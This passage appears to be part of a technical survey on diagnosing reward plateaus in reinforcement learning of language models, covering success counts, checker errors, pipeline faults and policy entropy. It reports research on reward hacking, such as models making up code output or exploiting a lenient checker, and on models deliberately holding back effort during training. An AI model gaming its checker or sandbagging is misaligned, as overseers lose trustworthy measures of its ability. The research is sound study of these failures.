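
The models were small, mostly 10.7 million parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they learned only from 9 million games played by a scripted player, so the researchers could control how often a model saw a timely switch. They then trained each model with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. Average reward was never near zero because the key usually works, but the rate of switching could stay flat. The experiment is therefore closer to a hard subset within a mixed run than to a run that fails on every task.

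Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. In 90 runs, the training games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, and none of these runs learned it. Those runs reduced the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because they kept rewarding the key.

One number, calculated before training, predicted which runs would take off. For each group in the planned run, the researchers calculated the chance that at least one attempt would switch at the right moment and win, then added up these chances:

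D = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

where qᵢ is the chance that one attempt at problem i succeeds this way and N is the group size. They fitted this curve to 400 runs:

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(3.47 log₁₀ D − 5.75))

About 10 expected successful groups give a one-in-ten chance of take-off, 35 give even odds, and 80 give nine in ten.

The number of groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Large groups often contained several successes, and the extra ones added little. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the number of runs that took off from 1 of 10 to all 10. A switch that no run had learned on the original budget appeared in 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the budget. The fitted curve predicted 15.1, but this agreement is partly expected because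 the curve was fitted to all the runs that started from a base model.

Near the threshold, a single run provides little evidence about a training method. At 35 expected groups, two runs with the same settings will end differently about half the time. An engineer who changes the learning rate and sees a take-off in one run may have been lucky, and one failed run is equally weak evidence against a change.

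The results favor continuing a flat run that has occasional successes over restarting it with the same settings. Restarting discards the small gains in success rate that the run has already made. With a fixed budget, a single run took off in 9 of 10 cases. Splitting that budget into fresh starts produced at least one take-off in 7 of 10 cases with two starts, 5 with four and 3 with eight. When the researchers continued runs that had failed to take off, 21 of 30 succeeded.

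The threshold of 35 successful groups will not carry over to other systems. The researchers tested twelve changes to the training recipe, and the number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or problems, but the threshold varied. Runs with lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups. A curve fitted to the other recipes failed to predict results for lower learning rates or new model sizes. The largest model they trained had 85 million parameters. They could not train OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, because it did not play whole games reliably enough.

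The count is also harder to use on a large reasoning model because an engineer has to estimate the probability of success by sampling, whereas Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could compute probabilities as small as one in 100,000 directly from their models. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is consistent with anything from 0 to about 180 expected successful groups in 1,000 steps of DELTA's size, a range that includes both hopeless runs and runs that are nearly certain to succeed. Ruling out 35 or more expected successful groups would take about 66,000 failed attempts, as many as 86 training steps produce.

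### When no attempt succeeds

When the true count of successes is zero, some methods try to find a signal in the failures. Three such methods failed on the hard star graphs of Prakash and Buvanesh. All three solved small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the base model already succeeded about 20% of the time, so the methods themselves worked.

VinePPO, the first of the three, scores each reasoning step by starting new attempts from just before and just after it and comparing how often they succeed. If both success rates are zero, the score is zero too, so the method gives detailed feedback only when the model sometimes reaches the answer.

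Progress Rewards makes the same comparison, but a different model, the prover, completes the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave nonzero scores to roughly 50% and 60% of steps, respectively. The model being trained still never succeeded, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike the model for their scores to help. A run can therefore have frequent nonzero advantages and still make no progress on the task.

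The remaining method, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards a model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which was meant to encourage variety. But when failure was nearly certain, its updates very strongly discouraged the sampled responses. With a weak KL penalty, responses grew longer and became repetitive. A stronger KL penalty early in training kept the run stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

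Mixing in suitable easier graphs did work, and nobody had to pick the right ones in advance. An equal mixture of all four graph types, including the two that had not helped when used alone, brought training reward to 1.0. One of the provers, trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, also solved about 65% of the hard graphs. An engineer can therefore train on easier problems and test regularly on the hard ones to see whether the skill is transferring before any hard problem contributes to the updates.

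These experiments used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and an artificial task, with most runs limited to 1,000 steps or 24 hours. They show that the three methods can fail when there are no successes, but not how often they would fail in mathematics or programming.

### Partial credit can rise without success

Programming tasks offer another measure of progress, the share of test cases that each program passes. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, this partial credit rose and leveled off on both HAS, where performance later jumped, and PREPEND, where it did not. Complete solutions distinguished the two families better, since the model produced a small number on HAS after the warm-up but none on PREPEND. Two families are too few to establish a rule, but they show that partial credit can rise without a later jump in performance.

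If each test checks whether a program correctly accepts or rejects a tape, a program that accepts everything passes every test whose correct answer is "accept". Learning to write valid programs would raise the score from zero to the share of such tests without any progress on the puzzle. Engineers can partly correct for this by comparing the score with that of trivial programs and by tracking results on the tests those programs fail.

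Sun and colleagues used partial credit as the training reward, so some rise in it was to be expected. A rise would be more informative in a run with a strict reward, where partial credit is only measured and nothing directly pushes the model toward it. The published DELTA experiments do not test how well such a rise would predict a jump.

### The probability of the reference answer

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the software can measure partial progress without test cases. After the model has written its reasoning, the software calculates the probability that the model would write the correct answer next. This takes one pass through the network and gives a number even when the model's sampled answer is wrong.

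*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced a method called VeriFree that uses this probability as the reward. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, the probability has the same average as the usual 0-or-1 reward and varies less. How much less depends on where the luck lies. Write π for the probability of the correct answer after a given piece of reasoning. The variance of the 0-or-1 reward is then

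E[π(1 − π)] + Var(π)

where the first term comes from sampling the final answer and the second from sampling the reasoning. VeriFree removes only the first. Suppose that the success rate is one in a thousand. If every attempt leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.001, a few passes will reveal the rate. If one attempt in a thousand finds the right method and the others have no chance, π is nearly always zero, and measuring it is little better than counting successes. Hard reasoning problems are probably closer to the second case.

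Long answers are also a problem, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. *RLPR* (2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead. The mean is more stable, but it can be high even when the model almost never writes the correct answer. For example, if nine tokens have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.001, the mean is 0.81 but the product is about 0.0004.

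Rewarding the logarithm of the probability avoids both extremes. A rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a million is tiny in absolute terms but adds 6.9 to the natural logarithm. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On long proofs, where exact matches are extremely unlikely, training on plain probability left Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the reference text, unchanged at 3.62. Training on log-probability lowered it to 3.04, but also shortened the reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9 and did no better than ordinary supervised training on the proofs.

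Their results on mathematics problems with short answers show that log-probability and success can move in opposite directions.

| Model and data | Training | Success rate, before and after | Average log-probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Supervised, no reasoning | 17.1% → 14.4% | −4.21 → −0.97 |
| Llama, MATH | 0-or-1 reward | 17.1% → 42.7% | −4.21 → −2.63 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 0-or-1 reward | 14.0% → 38.3% | −2.57 → −3.55 |

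*Success rates use the model's most likely token at each step. Log-probabilities are averages per answer token.*

Supervised training made the reference answers far more probable without making the model better at finding them. In the Qwen run, success nearly tripled while the average log-probability fell. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a 0-or-1 reward is barely different whether the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% or 0%, although the logarithm differs enormously. A model can therefore become confidently wrong on the problems it still fails, which lowers the average. Looking at each problem separately would reduce this effect.

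These models started with success rates of at least 10% under that measure, and the comparison covers the end of training. No one has tested whether the log-probability of the answer rises before a jump on problems that the model never solves. The log-probability is also of little use for most programming tasks, since a program can be correct without resembling the reference solution.

### Following a fixed set of hard problems

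In a mixed training set, improvement on easy problems can hide a complete lack of progress on hard ones. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking the problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. The set has to stay fixed, because if engineers redefine "hard" at each checkpoint as whatever the model currently fails, the success rate on the set will always be zero.

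Choosing problems because the model failed them also creates an illusion of progress, since some will be solved by chance in the next round of attempts. Zhu and colleagues replayed training from one checkpoint and tested on 134 initially unsolved problems from the Math-Beyond benchmark. An average of 12 became solved in one replay and 8.3 in the other, while an average of 5.3 previously solved problems became unsolved in each. If the model had a constant chance of about 0.15% of solving each problem per attempt, a single round of 64 attempts per problem would be enough to solve about 12 of the 134. To avoid mistaking this for learning, engineers can select the problems with one batch of attempts and measure the starting success rate with another.

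Zhu and colleagues also record the time to first positive, the first step at which a problem has at least one success. Average reward cannot show this event, but its measured timing depends heavily on how many attempts each checkpoint gets. Total successes are more informative alongside the number of problems with any success, because twelve successes on one problem may reflect a trick specific to it, while the same number spread across twelve problems suggests an approach that works on all of them. Testing 100 problems with 128 attempts each takes as many rollouts as about 17 of DELTA's training steps, so testing every 100 steps would add roughly 17% more rollouts.

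Someone also needs to read the successes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on single mathematics problems and found that problems the model had failed eight times in a row had unpredictable effects, with some improving its performance on other problems and others sharply reducing it. In one harmful case, the model correctly answered a geometry question by writing only "40", with no reasoning. GRPO gives a lone success like this a large positive advantage, whether it came from a sound method, a guess or a checker error. When a run has produced only a handful of successes, reading them all takes a few minutes and can show whether the count measures the intended skill.

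## Faults that look like a plateau

A run's reward curve looks the same whether the model never produces a correct answer, the checker rejects every correct answer, the run cuts off rollouts too early, or weight updates never reach the copy of the model that generates the rollouts. Counting successes doesn't distinguish these cases, because the last three are faults that can hold the count at zero however capable the model is. Engineers need other measurements, some of which mean something different on a plateau than in a run that is already earning reward.

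### Correct answers that score zero

Checkers can reject correct answers for trivial reasons. Verma describes checkers that compare text, so they mark 1/2 wrong when the stored answer is 0.5. Verma also describes reward functions that return no value, which the training software silently records as zero.

If the checker rejects a fraction f of correct answers at random, the model learns only from the remaining 1 − f. Under the growth law, the plateau lasts 1/(1 − f) times as long. Rejecting half of all correct answers extends a 500-step plateau to 1,000 steps, and rejecting 90% extends it to 5,000.

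Errors that follow a pattern can do less harm, because the model can learn to avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums of long decimals and added deliberate errors to an otherwise exact checker. With the exact checker, both models improved from about 20% success to about 90%. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting marker, the models dropped the marker and reached a similar accuracy, but later. The most extreme checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at the sums.

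That recovery depended on the checker passing some correct answers, and the models were already right on one sum in five. At a success rate of 0.1%, a checker that passes only 1% of correct answers would reward one attempt in 100,000. With 768 rollouts per step, that is one reward about every 130 steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that even random checker errors, besides slowing training, lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or the objective includes a KL penalty.

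Reading a sample of failures is a weak test for a broken checker when the task is hard. If the true success rate is 0.1% and the checker rejects everything, 100 failures have only about a 10% chance of including a correct answer. It is more efficient to run a second, more lenient checker over all the rollouts and read the ones that the two checkers grade differently.

Running the checker on known-correct solutions is a stronger test. If it passes 100 out of 100, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate at which it rejects such solutions. The set should include answers written in several ways, since a checker may accept the dataset's style and reject the model's.

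### Wrong answers that score one

Wrong acceptances at random put the flat line slightly above zero. If the checker accepts a share TPR of correct answers and a share FPR of wrong ones, the expected reward is

FPR + J·p, where J = TPR − FPR

and p is the true success rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of GRPO in which the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers lose or gain probability.

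On a hard task, most rewards can go to wrong answers even when J is close to 1. If p is 0.1% and FPR is 1%, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers. About 16% of groups of 16 then count as informative, compared with 1.6% under an exact checker, so an engineer tracking that share would think the run had plenty of training signal.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are more damaging. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every rollout earned a reward, so the groups no longer gave a useful signal and true accuracy stalled. Accepting any response that contained "Certainly" also caused a plateau, while accepting any that contained "python" drove accuracy almost to zero because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

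The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer gave a lower initial error rate than accepting them on both sides, but worse results. Using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two. In all these failures the training reward is flat near 1, so an engineer could mistake the plateau for success.

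Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theory of how accepted errors spread. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. In their simplest example, the model chooses among a correct answer with probability p_G, a wrong answer that the checker accepts with probability p_H, and an answer that it rejects. Gradient ascent on the reward then gives

d/dt ln(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p_G − p_H)(p_H − p_G)

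When the grader gives two answers the same reward, training widens the lead of the one that starts out more probable. A shortcut that the model tries 1% of the time would therefore crowd out a real solution that it finds 0.1% of the time. In a network with shared weights, the outcome also depends on whether updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones also raise the probability of wrong answers that the grader accepts.

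One experiment used Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker looked only at the last pair. Every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for that pair. The model first trained on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats showed the same pattern. Because the checker already accepted about 70% of answers at the start, the runs don't show how long a shortcut takes to emerge from a flat stretch.

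Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal such errors. Suppose two tasks use the same checker, but every accepted answer is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The rollouts, rewards and updates would be identical, so an alarm computed from them would go off in both cases or in neither. Detecting the errors therefore requires outside knowledge of what counts as correct. When the researchers labeled a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and used the labels to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were correct. During a plateau, the checker accepts so few answers that an engineer can label all of them.

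### Answers that never reach the checker intact

A model may solve a problem and still score zero because it wrote the answer in the wrong format. Format errors can persist if nothing discourages them directly. In *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, more than 20% of outputs still had format errors after 50 steps, and task completion leveled off below 40%. Adding a reward for correct format at each step quickly reduced these errors.

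But a format reward can also hide a plateau. Verma describes runs in which the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, so the total reward rises without the model getting better at the task. His remedy is to reward format only when the answer is also correct. Plotting format errors separately also helps, as does recording whether each zero came from an answer that was wrong, unreadable or cut off.

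The software can extract the wrong text even when few answers are unreadable. In one of Verma's evaluations, the model's reasoning used up a 512-token limit before it reached the answer, and a fallback rule took a number from the middle of the working, which made the trained model look broken. With a 2,048-token limit, the separate reasoning mode switched off and no fallback, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained model 89.5%.

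AReaL's *Diagnosing RL Performance*, a guide to an open-source training framework, recommends raising the length limit or filtering out very long rollouts if more than 5% of rollouts are cut off before the model has finished. The average can be misleading in a run that mixes easy and hard problems. If hard problems make up 5% of the data, a 5% truncation rate could mean that every attempt at them is cut short. A model may also ramble until it reaches the limit because it can't solve the problem. Continuing a sample of truncated rollouts under a higher limit shows whether any of them would have succeeded.

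Agents can run out of turns as well as tokens. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with a reward only for correct final answers. The agent's score climbed at first, then stalled near step 2,000, below the score of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Resuming the run with a limit of four turns raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that needed several searches. In another resumed run, a more accurate description of the search tool improved validation results while the training score barely moved.

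These were single runs, and some of the gain may have come from the extra training. Partial credit and changes to GRPO also raised the plateau somewhat, so the turn limit was only part of the problem. The agent was earning reward when it stalled, whereas a turn limit too low for every task would keep the reward at zero from the start.

### Updates that go the wrong way

If a programming mistake reverses the sign of the advantage, each update makes successes less likely. Under the growth law, a run that starts at a 0.1% success rate and would normally reach 50% at step 500 instead falls to about 0.05% by then. On an ordinary plot, the starting and final rates both look like zero. An engineer can catch the mistake by applying one small update to a single informative group and checking that the probability of the successful rollout rises.

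Besides KL divergence from the starting model, two standard metrics describe the updates. The gradient norm measures the overall size of the change implied by the training data. The clipped fraction is the share of tokens whose change in probability has reached the limit for a single step.

| Reading | Healthy run | Sign of a fault | How it can mislead on a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Above zero whenever a group is informative | Zero on an informative step, or sudden spikes | It is often zero because every group failed |
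| KL from the starting model | Slow growth, below about 0.5 | A sudden jump, or growth without any successes | It stays near zero even if everything works |
| Clipped fraction | Low | Close to 1 | It is zero if the software makes only one update per batch |

Verma suggests the KL limit as a starting point and advises engineers to measure their own. He also reports that such readings often give 30 to 100 steps' warning before reward breaks down, but that experience comes from runs where reward was high enough to fall.

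On a plateau, the readings are most useful when restricted to steps with an informative group. In the 32-billion-parameter run that Verma nearly stopped, average reward on those steps was 0.48. The loss is a poor guide even on these steps, because advantages within a group sum to zero and the loss can therefore be close to zero when the gradient is not.

Exploding gradients are easier to spot. Verma describes runs that fail on the first step, with a gradient norm of around a million, because they reuse GRPO's cap for GSPO. GSPO is a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses and needs a much smaller cap. Many setups shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds 1.0, so a norm logged afterwards will never show an explosion.

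Filtering can distort the reward curve too. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples new ones. AReaL offers a similar filter and logs two rewards, one for all rollouts and one for those used in training. On a very hard task, almost every group of 16 that survives the filter contains exactly one success, so the curve for rollouts used in training stays near 6.25% whether the true success rate is 0.01% or 0.1%.

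### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most setups use one program, the sampler, to generate rollouts and another, the trainer, to compute updates, each with its own copy of the weights. After an update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the sampler. Verma lists a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that silently skipped this transfer after the sampler had paused to free memory, so the reward never moved.

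The copies can also differ because engineers compress the sampler's weights. In Verma's tests with 4-bit weights, the trainer clipped 18.6% of tokens because the ratio between its probability for the token and the sampler's fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The compressed sampler was also about 5% slower.

To detect a mismatch, engineers log the two programs' probabilities for each sampled token. AReaL recommends checking that the average ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's stays very close to 1. The share of ratios outside a narrow range is more informative, because the ratios average 1 over the sampler's choices for any two distributions over the same tokens, even when the programs disagree. For example, if the sampler gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the trainer gives them 90% and 10%, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average exactly 1.

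A failed transfer of weights to the sampler is especially hard to detect on a plateau, because the weights have barely changed and the sampler's old copy still gives nearly the same probabilities. Verma suggests comparing the sampler's output for one prompt before and after a transfer. This works best after a deliberately large change to the weights.

Some setups let the sampler keep generating while the trainer updates the model, so part of each batch comes from an older version of the model. AReaL advises turning this overlap off if it seems to be hindering learning. If reward then starts to rise, outdated rollouts were probably the cause of the flat curve.

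### Positive controls

A short run on tasks that the model already solves some of the time is a natural positive control for the whole training loop, meaning a test that should succeed if the loop works. Under the growth law, a run that takes 500 steps to go from 0.1% to 50% would take only about two steps to go from 30% to 50%. Real runs are slower and noisier, but a control that stays flat for 50 steps strongly suggests a fault. If the advantage has the wrong sign, the control's reward falls.

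AReaL's guide recommends measuring the model's success rate before training and then training on the test set. If reward rises on the test set but not on the training set, the training data may be too hard or of poor quality. If it rises on neither, the guide suggests changing the batch size, learning rate or base model, or starting with supervised training. A separate set of easy problems would be better for this check, because training on the test set makes it useless for measuring progress later.

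Verma used grade-school mathematics for this purpose, and accuracy climbed to about 94–95%. This kind of run can pass even when the length limit is too low for harder problems. Counting the tokens in known-correct solutions to the hard problems helps to detect this.

Brief supervised training on worked solutions tests the data and the training code without involving the reward. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps, and the share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. Both figures come from predicting the next token of a correct solution, so they can improve while the model's own answers remain unusable. The model should therefore also generate some answers of its own for the checker to score. If a few now pass, reinforcement learning can continue from that checkpoint, because some answers will earn a reward.

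A model could also hold back effort during training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that output monitoring and brief supervised training exposed this in models deliberately built to do it.

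## Policy entropy and the diversity of attempts

A run with no faults can still get stuck because the model keeps making nearly the same attempt. Policy entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, is the usual measure of how much its attempts can vary. It appeals to engineers when reward is flat because they can compute it even if no attempt has succeeded. But entropy also changes for many reasons unrelated to progress on the task.

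### From one token to a run average

At each position in a rollout, the entropy of the next token is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose only three tokens are possible. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.03, while 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.15. The training software averages these values over all the tokens in a batch.

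Most tokens are nearly certain because they finish a word or copy part of a formula, so average entropy depends mostly on the uncertain minority. If a fifth of the tokens had an entropy of 1.03 and the rest 0.05, the average would be about 0.25. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that RLVR mainly changes the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain in the base model. Average entropy can also fall while very uncertain tokens become more common. In *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), this happened between steps 140 and 220 with tokens whose entropy was above 6.8, though they remained rare.

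Changes in the rollouts can distort average entropy too. When a model repeats a phrase, it assigns a very high probability to each next token, so long repetitive rollouts lower the average. Entropy also varies between prompts. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) removed this variation in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* by testing every checkpoint on the same 200 prompts.

### Why rewarded tokens lower entropy

Suppose that at some point in a solution the model chooses one token 90% of the time and another 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If an attempt with the common token earns a reward, the update might raise that token to 95%, and entropy falls to 0.20. If an attempt with the rare token earns the reward, the split might become 85% to 15%, and entropy rises to 0.42. Penalizing the common token raises entropy, and penalizing the rare one lowers it. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived these four cases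 for GRPO in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*.

Successful attempts consist mostly of common tokens, so rewarding them usually lowers entropy. The next rollouts are then more alike, and further rewards reinforce the same tokens. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained only on successes but stayed high when they trained only on failures. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell from about 0.25 to almost zero under ordinary GRPO, mostly within 50 steps.

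Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combined the four cases in one formula:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p·A)

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. The covariance is positive when the more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. Hao and colleagues found that this formula predicted entropy changes for individual tokens poorly, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08, and their own version reached 0.61 to 0.72. Yu and colleagues obtained a rank correlation of 0.99 between checkpoints by replacing p·A with the measured change in the model's output scores. Their result confirms the mechanism, but an engineer can calculate it only after the change has happened.

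A rare success on a plateau can have the opposite effect. In a group of 16 attempts with one success, GRPO strongly raises the probability of the successful attempt's tokens and slightly lowers that of each failure's tokens. These changes roughly cancel where all 16 attempts choose the same token at the same point, so the net effect is to favor tokens that only the successful attempt chose. Those tokens were probably rare, so entropy can rise at first where the successful attempt differed from the failures.

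### The fit between entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues proposed that a model trades entropy for performance at a predictable rate. They trained 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. In each case, accuracy on test problems closely followed

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and its training data. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, for example, accuracy is 41% at an entropy of 0.5 and 57% at 0.1. It can never exceed 60%, the value at zero entropy.

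Two constants were enough to fit curves of more than 200 points. For the Qwen2.5 models, constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The constants barely depended on the training algorithm and changed smoothly with model size. On average over 11 runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

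In all of these runs, accuracy rose from the start. Cui and colleagues matched the difficulty of the training problems to each model family and discarded every prompt whose attempts all succeeded or all failed. During a plateau, that filter would discard nearly all the data.

The formula also fails on a plateau. Rearranged, it gives exp(H) = (b − R)/a, so constant accuracy implies constant entropy. If entropy changes while accuracy stays at zero, the formula fits only if a = b = 0, which predicts that accuracy will never rise. An engineer who fitted it during the plateau in Sun and colleagues' HAS run might therefore have predicted that the run would never improve, though its accuracy later jumped.

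Later studies found exceptions even in runs with rising reward. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy then stayed near that value, yet accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

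In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy curves, but the run with the larger batch performed much better throughout. Yu and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with one of them, GTPO, lost almost all its entropy early on but still solved 61% of MATH500 problems, up from 49% before training.

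Other results suggest that losing entropy early can hurt learning. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy was mostly gone by about step 175, and learning then stagnated. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that algorithms that lost entropy early performed much worse on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate apps. It also reports that test accuracy correlates with the total entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint. That correlation is weaker evidence, because the total can only grow during training and will correlate with anything else that grows.

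### What else moves entropy

Training settings can change entropy directly. In GRPO, a token usually stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved more than 20% in the favored direction within a batch. The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens, because a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't rise by a fifth. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, rare tokens in successful attempts could gain more, and entropy rose instead of collapsing. When they let probabilities fall by up to 28%, rare tokens in failed attempts lost more, and entropy collapsed further.

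Jin and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch of rollouts. With more updates, entropy fell faster under the usual limits and rose faster when the upper limit was raised. But making only one update per batch does not prevent collapse. Xu and colleagues saw nearly the same fall in entropy with one update as with eight, although the learning rate was almost three times higher for the single update.

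In Jin and colleagues' experiments, policy entropy fell further when the training set was smaller, and usually also when its problems were similar to one another. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on about 17,000.

Entropy can change even when the reward contains no information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a simplified model with random rewards. To first order, the rewards have no average effect on entropy, but the clipping limits do. For the lopsided token probabilities typical of language models, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. A checker that occasionally accepts wrong answers at random produces something close to this situation, as do lucky guesses, which are the main source of early reward on long problems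 in Huang and colleagues' theory.

Too much entropy can also stall a run. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the higher upper limit. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and volatile after step 100, while performance leveled off. Most of the increase came from attempts with negative advantages. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), small models trained as agents showed bursts of entropy after reward had leveled off, and one model's reward on a shopping task then dropped abruptly. A jump in entropy is not always harmful. In *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), entropy jumped during self-distillation, a phase in which the model learns from its own output, but accuracy on two benchmarks held steady.

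### Plateaus at high and zero reward

Much of the research on entropy and plateaus concerns runs in which the model has already learned a lot. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a GRPO run into a rising stage and a late plateau. In the rising stage, entropy fell fastest in failed attempts, while garbled text, mixed languages and badly formatted answers became less common. On the plateau, an update changed the probability of over 99% of tokens by less than 0.06. The larger changes were mainly to uncertain tokens, especially numbers and mathematical symbols.

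At that stage the model still solves many prompts on some attempts and fails on others, so it keeps receiving updates. On a plateau at zero reward, token probabilities may be just as stable because the model receives no updates. An engineer therefore can't tell from changes in token probabilities alone whether a model has nearly finished learning or has not begun.

An alarm for entropy collapse can also go off when the policy is just learning the answer format. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, counts a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if reward has also leveled off. Its remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and resume with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. On a zero-reward plateau, the reward condition is always met, so any sustained fall in entropy would trigger the alarm.

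A run can also fall from high reward to zero. One of Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models solved 60.8% of MATH500 problems at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and the share of responses with a boxed answer had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time contained no differences in reward, so the run had little training signal to help it recover. Response length and missing answers explain this failure better than entropy does.

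### Measuring diversity across rollouts

Token entropy measures the randomness of individual token choices, but attempts can differ in many words and still use the same method. Engineers can compare whole rollouts more directly, though some comparisons take more work than others.

| Measure | How it works | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct final answers | Count the different answers to one prompt | Almost none, since the checker already extracts them | Different methods that lead to the same answer |
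| N-gram overlap | Compare short runs of words in each pair of rollouts | Low; 16 rollouts make 120 pairs | Reworded copies, which look new |
| Clusters of methods | Have another model group rollouts by approach | High; the model must read each rollout, and people must check its groups | Differences within a method, and the grouping model's own errors |
| Spread of hidden representations | Average the distances between the rollouts' activations | Moderate; the software must save or recompute activations | The reason for a distance, which may be length or style |

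Counting distinct answers ignores how often each one occurs. Suppose two groups of 16 rollouts each contain four distinct answers, which occur 8, 4, 2 and 2 times in the first group and 13, 1, 1 and 1 times in the second. If we compute the entropy from each answer's share of the rollouts, its exponential gives an effective number of answers, about 3.4 for the first group and 2.0 for the second.

Final answers are the easiest to track. Deng and colleagues drew 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems and found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers much more than supervised training did. Answers should converge somewhat as a model becomes more accurate, because correct attempts agree. But when every attempt scores zero, convergence means that either the model is settling on a wrong answer or the stored answer is wrong. If 15 of 16 zero-scoring attempts agree, an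 engineer should check the stored answer first.

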